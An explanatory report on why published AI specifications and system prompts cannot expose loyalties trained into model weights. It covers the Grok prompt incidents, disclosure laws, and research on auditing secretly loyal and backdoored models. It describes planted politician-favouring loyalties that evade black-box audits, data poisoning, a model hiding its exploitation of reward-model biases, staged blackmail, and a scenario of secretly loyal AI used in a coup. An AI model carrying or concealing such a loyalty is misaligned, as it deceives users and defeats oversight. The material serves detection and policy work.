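# Why publishing an AI model's specification and system prompt does not reveal loyalties trained into its weights, and which checks could

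## Specifications, system prompts, weights and hidden loyalties

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how those models should behave, and some laws now require them to. A specification states the behavior the developer intends; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. A system prompt contains instructions that the developer's software places before every conversation. The model is separate from both documents. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model responds. A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into the weights, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state.

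Suppose a developer publishes a specification that commits its assistant to treating political candidates even-handedly. The system prompt, also public, contains little more than a request for helpful and accurate answers. A journalist reads both, finds no problem, asks the assistant to summarise each candidate's programme and gets fair summaries. But when a user mentions being undecided in a closely fought district, the assistant starts to favour one candidate, listing that candidate's achievements first and leaving out the scandals. Both documents are genuine and the system prompt is in use, but the bias comes from the weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models that similarly favour one politician only in certain conversations.

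### How training produces weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The model's weights are the strengths of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Programmers don't set them by hand. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody can tell how it will treat a given politician by reading them.

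Training has two main phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the kinds of answers the grader scores highly become more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks a sum, or another AI model.

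Everything used in these training phases affects the same set of numbers, the model's weights. The weights contain no record of which example or grader produced which habit.

### How the two documents reach the model

Each time someone uses the model, software joins the system prompt to the user's message, and the model computes its answer from both. The prompt for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, opens by naming the model and its maker, then lists its tools, such as web search. If the developer deletes a line from the prompt, that line has no effect on the next conversation.

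Prompts are the easiest place to interfere with a model because they are so easy to change. In 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa; xAI blamed a rogue employee and made the prompt public. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* welcomed the move because a public prompt exposes that kind of tampering. But it also pointed out that a company with a long-term plan to sway opinion could do so more subtly through fine-tuning, which would leave no trace in the prompt.

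A specification is a statement of intent, and it changes the weights only through training. If the developer took it off its website tomorrow, the model would behave exactly as it did today. How the text gets into training varies. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to follow a constitution, describes three stages:

1. An AI model writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings, and the researchers train their model on these documents.
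2. A model answers questions to which the rules apply, with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep only the answers consistent with the constitution, then train on the questions and answers with the constitution removed. What began as an instruction becomes a habit.
3. Another model, acting as grader, checks fresh answers against the constitution, and its verdicts supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

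Anthropic's practice is broadly similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the constitution to create training data: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might matter, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers.

The specification does affect a model's behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail in a staged test fell from 65% to 19%. But another of their experiments shows that the same constitution can produce models that behave differently. They used sections of the constitution to generate conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section more closely. A model trained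 on the rewritten conversations misbehaved in about 1% of staged tests, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewriting. Because the constitution was the same both times, reading it could not show someone which of the two models they were using.

*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values. The text was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was part of the model's training, and in January 2026 the company published the full constitution, which is more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Until then, anyone who judged the model by its prompt was missing the longer and more important document. Weiss could recover the text because the model had learned it well enough to repeat it, but a disposition learned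 from examples may have no text for the model to recite.

Developers themselves are fairly open about the distance between a specification and a model. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, present the document as a description of Anthropic's intentions, warn that Claude's behaviour may not match it, and add that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls that company's specification "an interface, not an implementation" and makes clear that it is not a complete account of training. It lists four reasons why OpenAI's models depart from the document:

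- training may lag behind a revision of the text;
- training may teach the wrong thing by accident;
- training cannot cover every situation;
- a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

All four are accidents. A hidden loyalty is a departure that somebody wanted, and the list has no entry for it.

Models depart from their specifications by accident often enough that a deliberate departure can be mistaken for an accident. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, the lowest, and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, the highest. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the latest model tested, scored 87%. If an outsider finds that such a model favors a politician, the most likely explanation is an ordinary training failure, and the developer can give that explanation whether or not it is true.

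### What counts as a hidden loyalty

The research literature mostly uses the term "secret loyalty". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, when that loyalty has not been disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper by the research organisation Forethought, makes explicit that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

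The secrecy and intent conditions each exclude many cases. If a developer writes into its specification that the model should promote the company's own products, the loyalty is overt, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. A model that favours a party because its training data happened to do so is biased, which may be just as harmful, but nobody planted the bias. Some cases are hard to classify. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, the individual was Musk, and xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a hidden loyalty, though users would have seen the same answers either way. Behavioural tests can show that a model favours someone, but an investigator needs evidence about how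 the developer made the model to learn whether anyone intended it.

Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how broadly they activate and by the range of actions they produce. The narrowest loyalties appear only in response to a fixed signal, such as a password, while the broadest lead the model to check every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The model may be limited to one action fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular flaw into software, or it may choose whatever would serve the principal best in the situation.

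A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is close to what security researchers call a backdoor, where a set trigger produces a set response. One that is broad in both resembles a human agent working under cover. The imaginary assistant falls somewhere between. Its activation condition, the circumstances in which the loyalty appears, is a kind of user rather than a password, and it slants its answers in whatever way the conversation allows. A tester may never happen to meet a narrow condition, while a broad loyalty appears more often but may look each time like an ordinary judgement call.

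### What a sceptical reader would have to check

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a one-page prompt to a terabyte of weights, into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Two people whose hashes match can be confident that they have the same file.

A developer can commit to a set of weights by publishing their hash. If it publishes the hash in March, it cannot give an inspector different weights in June without the inspector noticing. The weights can stay private in the meantime.

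The prover is whoever makes a claim about a model, in this case the developer. The verifier is whoever checks it, perhaps a regulator, a customer or an outside auditor. A good procedure protects the verifier even when the prover is lying.

None of this reveals whether a file is harmless. The weights of a disloyal model have a perfectly good hash. What these tools can do is tie one claim to the next, and to get from a published document to the model that answers the public, a verifier needs five claims to be true:

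1. The published document is the one used. The developer trained towards this specification, the specification covers this model, and this system prompt is the one placed before users' conversations.
2. The declared inputs are all the inputs. No further data, grader, code or round of training went in. One undeclared batch of examples about the favoured politician would make this false.
3. The declared run produced these weights. A developer could describe one training run truthfully and then present the weights from another.
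4. These weights are the ones being served. Users reach most models over a network and see only answers, so the company could show an auditor one set of weights and run a different one.
5. Nothing in the declared inputs itself creates a loyalty. A complete and honest list may still include examples, or a grader, that tilt the model towards the politician.

Publication alone establishes none of the five. A published specification proves only that the developer wrote it. The claims also depend on one another. An expert could review all the declared data and find no problems, but the review would establish nothing about the model in use if the developer had also trained on other data. Doubts also compound. A verifier who is 90% sure of each claim, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 59% sure of all five together (0.9⁵).

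AI Futures Project argues that publishing a specification discourages a company from secretly training towards a different one, because regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. If the law protected and rewarded whistleblowers, an employee told to train towards a secret specification would also have good reason to report it. Publication therefore helps, because it makes secret training a breach of a public statement for which someone can be held responsible. But this safeguard requires an employee who knows about the secret training. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems and directs them to make the next generation secretly loyal, so that no other human finds out. The report also says that government officials or foreign adversaries might introduce a loyalty, and a developer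 that doesn't know about it can publish its documents in good faith.

Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the models themselves, their training data and their training code. If the developer supplies the copies they examine, the auditors must still check that the public is using the same model.

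## What publication duties cover and what they leave out

Publishing a system prompt is a good defence against crude tampering, and Grok provided an example in May 2025. By xAI's account, an employee changed the instructions of the Grok bot on Musk's social network, X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes a test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She showed the bot a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers usually vary between attempts, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer into its instructions.

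xAI explained itself nearly two days later. The employee had got round the company's review of prompt changes and had broken its internal policies by directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change a prompt without review. It also put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone can look through the past versions of a file. Among the instructions that people could now read was one telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The company had blamed an employee in February too, after Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

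If the prompts had been public before May, anyone could have spotted a new line about South Africa by comparing the file with the previous day's version. But this check works only if the public file always matches the prompt in use. If staff copy prompts to GitHub by hand, an employee who avoids the review can also leave the public copy unchanged.

xAI said in a statement, reproduced in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, that the May change was made to the bot's prompt. The exact wording is still uncertain. AI Futures Project quotes a paragraph that is supposed to be the added text, but Grok itself produced that paragraph and may have made it up. Some people suspected that the instruction had entered through a separate tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

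### The argument for publishing prompts and specifications

AI Futures Project begins its case for publication with how long each kind of interference takes. Anyone with access can edit a system prompt in minutes, while training a model towards a specification takes weeks or months and thousands of example answers. An impulsive executive or angry employee is therefore more likely to edit the prompt. For this reason, the most flagrant abuses up to 2025 had come through the prompt, and publishing it would expose such abuses.

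For full confidence, AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their specifications as well. It does not ask for the whole training process, which it considers impractical for companies to release and for outsiders to read. It would let companies black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making techniques the model must never mention, if outside experts read them and vouched that they contained nothing else alarming.

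AI Futures Project concedes that a patient company could get round a rule about publishing prompts by fine-tuning its model. Fine-tuning also gets round a rule about publishing specifications. The group is confident that people would know if OpenAI tried to smuggle something sinister into its specification, but the document would reveal this only if OpenAI wrote it down. The developer of the imaginary assistant that favours one candidate has no reason to mention the candidate in a public document, and can train on examples that the document does not describe. The rule therefore relies on companies not daring to publish a false specification, which depends on someone being able to expose the lie.

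### Grok in July 2025

In early July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt. The prompts were already public, and Willison, a programmer whose weblog follows system prompts, looked there for the cause. His best guess included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In its post-mortem, xAI blamed different wording, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

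Two months after xAI promised the public a chance to review every prompt change, the published prompt lacked the relevant wording. Willison attributed this to a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update the public files automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would address accidental omissions, but they would not stop a company from deliberately publishing one prompt and using another.

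Even the right wording might have explained only part of what happened. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models first learn from unfiltered online data and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part. The effect of a line in a prompt depends on the model's weights, so a published line that is harmless in one model could be disastrous in another.

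xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. When users asked it about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. One search that Willison recorded was for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI explained that the model, asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. The explanation mentions no instruction to consult Musk.

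xAI's remedy was to add a line to the prompt, and it posted the change on GitHub. The new line required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If xAI's account is right, nobody deliberately gave Grok the habit of consulting Musk's views, and the old prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI fixed the problem by editing the prompt, which left the weights that had produced the habit unchanged. Users discovered the habit because they could see Grok's searches, but a model that had absorbed one person's opinions during training could repeat them without searching.

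### What developers publish by choice

No law made xAI publish its prompts, and companies differ in what they release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024. xAI has a public repository of prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. Willison nevertheless wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat systems' prompts. Whatever the reason for leaving xAI out, a repository can be out of date, so it is worth checking when the company last updated it.

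A published prompt can be informative when the developer has a stake in the subject. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the suspension and to treat the controls like any other political topic, giving a fair account rather than personal opinions. Readers can judge whether that is a fair instruction from a company writing about its own dispute with a government, but they cannot tell from the text whether Claude follows it.

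Most published disclosures are incomplete. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own products, and supplied no system prompt. The model gave the correct date, and it still did so, in French, when Willison added a system prompt telling it to speak French. OpenAI was evidently placing its own text before the customer's instructions. Another user extracted what appeared to be the hidden text, which was mundane and consisted mostly of settings for length and format. But OpenAI's customers had no official document describing it.

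### What the law requires

Five relevant sets of rules differ in what disclosures they require and who can see them. Of the three American state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Documents | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework for catastrophic risk; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; risk summaries; incident reports | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and risks from internal use |
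| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | The public, with redactions; the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
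| EU AI Act, Article 53 | August 2025 | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; summary of training content | Regulators on request; those companies; the public for the summary |
| US executive order on "unbiased" AI | July 2025, through later guidance and contracts | Evidence of neutrality, which may include the prompt and specification | The agency buying the model |

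None of the five requires a developer to show that the weights it serves came from the training its documents describe. The state laws do not even require developers to publish a specification or a system prompt.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The full law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as the risk that a model contributes, in one of a few ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Those ways include giving expert help with a biological weapon and carrying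 out a cyberattack without human oversight. A developer could therefore publish a complete and accurate transparency report for an assistant that slants its summaries of election candidates.

One provision comes near the problem by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, by insiders as well as outsiders. But a developer has to report tampering as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or fits one of the law's other categories of serious harm. The provision also may not cover a change ordered by the chief executive, since that change was arguably authorised.

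The law also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Further training that changed only how the model treats one politician might not count as substantial.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace much of the original text with California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate adds an ownership statement, in which a large privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous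 five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The statement at least gives a tester some names to try when looking for a principal, though it would not identify an executive with few shares or a foreign government with none.

Illinois goes furthest of the states. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. The audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer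 published. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The auditor's job is to decide whether the developer complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk. An auditor could do that thoroughly without looking at the post-training data. The bill also requires machine-readable summaries to help with "verification of model claims", but the claims in those summaries concern catastrophic risk.

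*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. California is still deciding how detailed the frameworks should be. The law does not currently require companies to make any claims about loyalty, so officials have few to verify.

The EU AI Act requires more information about training. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must document its training methods, its main design choices, what it designed the model to optimise for, and the origin of its data. Regulators can request this documentation, and the European Commission can also evaluate the model and request access to it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. A truthful account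 under Annex XI would mention a deliberate loyalty, but a provider could falsely leave it out, and it does not have to submit evidence that the documented process produced the weights in use.

The American procurement rules come closest to describing the problem. President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The imaginary assistant would plainly break that rule. But the order also calls for guidance that lets vendors show they are open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specification, evaluations or similar documents, and that avoids requiring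 disclosure of the weights where practicable. A vendor whose model has a hidden loyalty could disclose a genuine system prompt and specification that don't mention it.

### Who would expose a false specification

AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers to deter companies from publishing a false specification. It compares this to a car maker lying about emissions, and expects that if an employee reported the lie, the company would face at least a securities fraud charge.

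Courts can punish a lie once somebody has evidence of the truth. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. But it also had to report the accident to federal and state regulators, and the full account came out after California suspended its permit. Investors sued, and the court compared the public statements with the regulatory record. In March 2025 it let key claims proceed because the gaps were large enough to support allegations that the company had knowingly made false statements.

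The investors could point to an accident and compare two records, but a hidden loyalty may produce neither an accident nor a second record. The laws above create many new records, which Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs to use in the same way, but a record of catastrophic-risk assessments gives no one a reason to doubt a specification's account of political fairness.

The Cruise ruling also suggests that specifications are hard to prove false. The court allowed claims over the term "Level 4", which has a technical definition in the car industry. It rejected claims over "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. If a developer promises that a model will treat politicians even-handedly, "even-handedly" has no technical definition either. The promise also describes what the developer intends, and developers already warn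 that their models fall short of their intentions. The statement "we trained this model on no data intended to favour any political candidate" would be easier to test in court.

SB 53 adds little here because it forbids only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It doesn't cover a false statement about political neutrality unless the developer has tied that statement to one of these subjects. Otherwise, only general fraud and consumer protection law could apply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so if an employee had secretly tampered with the model, the company would not be liable for false statements it reasonably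 and honestly believed.

The chance that someone reports a secret specification depends on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who learns of it has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If twenty people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If five know, it is 41%. If one insider acts alone, no colleague knows and the chance is zero. Real employees influence one another, and a frightened team may all stay silent, but large conspiracies are still more likely to be exposed than small ones. Whistleblower protection is best suited to cases like AI Futures Project's example, in which a chief executive gives an alignment team secret orders.

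A lone insider is a different problem, because the company is a victim and wants to catch the person responsible, relying on its own controls to do so. In May 2025 an xAI employee got past the review of prompt changes, and the company found out because Grok was bringing up South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball. If the change had affected only undecided voters in closely contested districts, it might have lasted much longer.

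Even an employee who sees evidence of a trained-in loyalty may have limited protection. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect reports of a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or of a violation of the law's transparency rules. An engineer who prepares post-training data and notices hundreds of flattering examples about one politician may not hold a covered job, and the examples may not be evidence of either problem. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to other employees, including those who report violations of SB 53, but the engineer would need to know that secretly favouring a politician broke some law.

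When the leaders themselves are responsible, they also control much of the evidence, because they decide who can see the training data and how long the company keeps it. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses. But a report needs evidence to support it. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but not the data, code or checkpoints from which an investigator could work out how they trained the model.

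## Testing a finished model for a hidden loyalty

An auditor could examine the model itself instead of its specification and system prompt, and would then not have to trust anything the developer said about training. A good enough test would find a hidden loyalty no matter who had planted it, even if an outsider had slipped poisoned documents into the training data. In research that Lamerton and Roger cite, about 250 such documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

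A black-box audit uses only the model's answers, which any customer can collect. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights, which stay the same across conversations, and its activations, which are the internal numbers it computes from the text of each conversation.

### Models with a known loyalty

To measure how well black-box audits work, Lamerton and Roger built models whose loyalty they already knew. They used versions of Alibaba's openly available Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models were loyal to a politician, whom Lamerton and Roger do not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants, and they refused to help equally extreme supporters of other politicians.

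The researchers first confirmed that the loyalty was present, using test conversations from an AI model that had not produced training data. In models of all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 conversations that met its condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of the conversations about the same politician that did not meet the condition, and in at most one of the 100 about somebody else. In everyday conversations, the models' word-by-word predictions hardly differed from those of the original Qwen models.

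A tester who samples ordinary conversations is therefore unlikely to notice the loyalty. If one conversation in 10,000 meets the condition and the loyalty appears in 70% of those, the tester would need about 43,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Asking the model

Real auditors may have a tip-off or no information at all, so Lamerton and Roger tested five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five techniques:

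- asking the model directly whom it serves;
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it has to continue a half-finished admission;
- writing the start of a supposedly private note in which it plans its answer;
- dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a sentence about its loyalty;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each technique had ten prompts, and the researchers collected three answers to each, which makes 30 answers per technique for each model and level.

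| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique on any of the three models | Five techniques combined, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 33% | 5% to 17% |

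Knowing the principal helped auditors much more than knowing the condition. Auditors at level 3 knew what kind of user set off the loyalty but found nothing in 450 answers from the three models. Auditors at level 4 knew only the politician's name and found the loyalty in 21 of 450. Just over half of those 21 came from asking directly, the simplest technique.

A technique that failed in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 11%. Pooling the results across techniques gives 0 successes in 150 attempts for each model, which lowers that limit to about 2%. An auditor with a large budget could ask thousands of times in case the model occasionally reveals its loyalty.

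However, a model often invents a secret when an auditor presses it to reveal one. The AI judge that scored these audits flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 held up when the researchers checked them by hand. The researchers could discard the other 35 because they knew the true principal, condition and behaviour, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know.

### Automated audits and innocent models that look loyal

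Questioning a model may fail because it can have a disposition without being able to describe it. Lamerton and Roger therefore also used Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke the behaviour. An auditing model receives brief instructions, invents scenarios and plays the user over many turns, and an AI judge scores the conversations. The researchers ran 20 audits for each tested model at each level of knowledge.

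At levels 1 to 3 the loyalty never appeared, and at level 4 the judge's scores for the disloyal models were still similar to those for untrained ones. At level 5, where Petri was given the exact kind of angry supporter to play, the loyalty appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of 20 of the 7B model and 8 of 20 of the largest.

But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with an extreme user whoever that user supports. With only 20 audits each, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61% for the model trained to be loyal and from 48% to 85% for the original. An auditor comparing the two without knowing which was which might well have concluded that the original had the hidden loyalty.

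These results come from one family of fairly small models and one narrow loyalty, and detection rates for a broader loyalty might be quite different. The loyalty activated less reliably in conversations Petri improvised than in the prepared test set, which made it harder to find but also less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make such a loyalty more reliable.

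### Searching through principals and conditions

An auditor without a tip-off can search systematically. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing possible principals and activation conditions, auditing every combination, and comparing how often the model favours each principal. With 50 principals, 40 conditions and 20 audits per combination, the search takes 40,000 audits.

The auditor must then separate real hits from noise. Suppose the right combination produces loyal-looking behaviour in half of its audits, as the 7B model did at level 5, and each of the 1,999 wrong combinations does so in a fifth. An auditor who flags every combination with at least 9 hits in 20 audits has a 75% chance of flagging the right one, and will also flag about 20 wrong ones. Running another 100 audits on each flagged combination would add only about 2,000 audits and would almost certainly identify the right one if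 it was flagged.

Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search is too expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. A government or a large company could probably afford 40,000 automated conversations, but the limit of 40 circumstances is arbitrary. The imaginary assistant favours one candidate only when the user is undecided and also lives in a closely fought district. Forty circumstances make 780 pairs, so testing every pair would take 780,000 conversations. Testing every combination of three would take nearly 10 million.

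Principals are much easier to list than conditions. An attacker can choose almost any condition, but a loyalty worth planting has to benefit someone, and that person or an ally needs a way to influence the training. For an assistant that millions of voters use, the list might include the developer, its executives and main owners, a few governments and the leading candidates. An auditor could test 50 names with 150 answers each, or 7,500 answers in total, without guessing any condition. On Lamerton and Roger's three main models, the right name would have produced five to nine genuine detections. On three further versions of the 7B model that they built, it would have produced one or none.

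With a list of names, the auditor can also make a fair comparison by repeating a conversation and changing only the name. If the imaginary assistant puts achievements first and leaves out scandals for only one candidate, a general habit of flattering politicians cannot explain the difference. Lamerton and Roger tried such matched controls on the 7B model, replacing its principal with four other politicians. At level 5, the five questioning techniques detected loyalty to the true principal in 18% of 50 answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. The margins of error overlap, but Petri's scores pointed the same way on three of four measures. In the Petri comparison at level 4, the true principal no longer stood out. Matched controls can therefore confirm a suspicion, but only if the auditor creates conditions in which the loyalty appears.

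Some loyalties extend to people who resemble the principal. Another 7B model that Lamerton and Roger built encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, or perhaps 13 after allowing for the judge's mistakes. The effect was greatest for politicians similar to the principal. One of them benefited in 9 of 17 conversations, while a more distant figure benefited in none of 11. An auditor who had left the principal off the list might still have caught this loyalty by testing someone from the same political camp. Yet questions that didn't name the principal exposed nothing in this model either.

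A model's own output may also reveal what triggers its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built for testing auditing methods, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Four of the models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. An AI investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when a tool made the models write many messages as if they were users, they wrote some in which the user said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

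Lamerton and Roger also had their models write users' messages, but this did not work until the auditor knew the principal. They used ten prompts, while Sheshadri and colleagues had a helper model generate a varied set, which may explain some of the difference. The AuditBench tool also did much worse on the models that were hardest to audit. Still, an auditor should try it before starting on 40,000 audits, because it does not require a list of conditions.

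### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger did not test any white-box methods. They conclude in the conference abstract of their study that auditors will probably need both these methods and training-data screening, which caught poisoned examples in their experiment.

A white-box audit checks whether the model treats one person or organisation as special. Any capable model has internal representations of famous politicians, so finding one does not show a hidden loyalty. The auditor has to show that one politician's representation influences the model's answers in a way that the representations of comparable politicians do not.

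In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective in a Claude model without being told what it was. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the model had learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the AI graders that developers use in training. One was a bias towards chocolate in recipes. The model exploited these biases in its answers and hid that it was doing so. Direct questions did not expose the objective, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts, could help auditors find it.

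This objective was easier to find than a narrow loyalty would be, because it produced dozens of odd habits in everyday conversations. Earlier successes on this model also relied heavily on access to its training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An outside auditor may have only the weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that can work without the training data. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the text has to carry information about what the model was representing.

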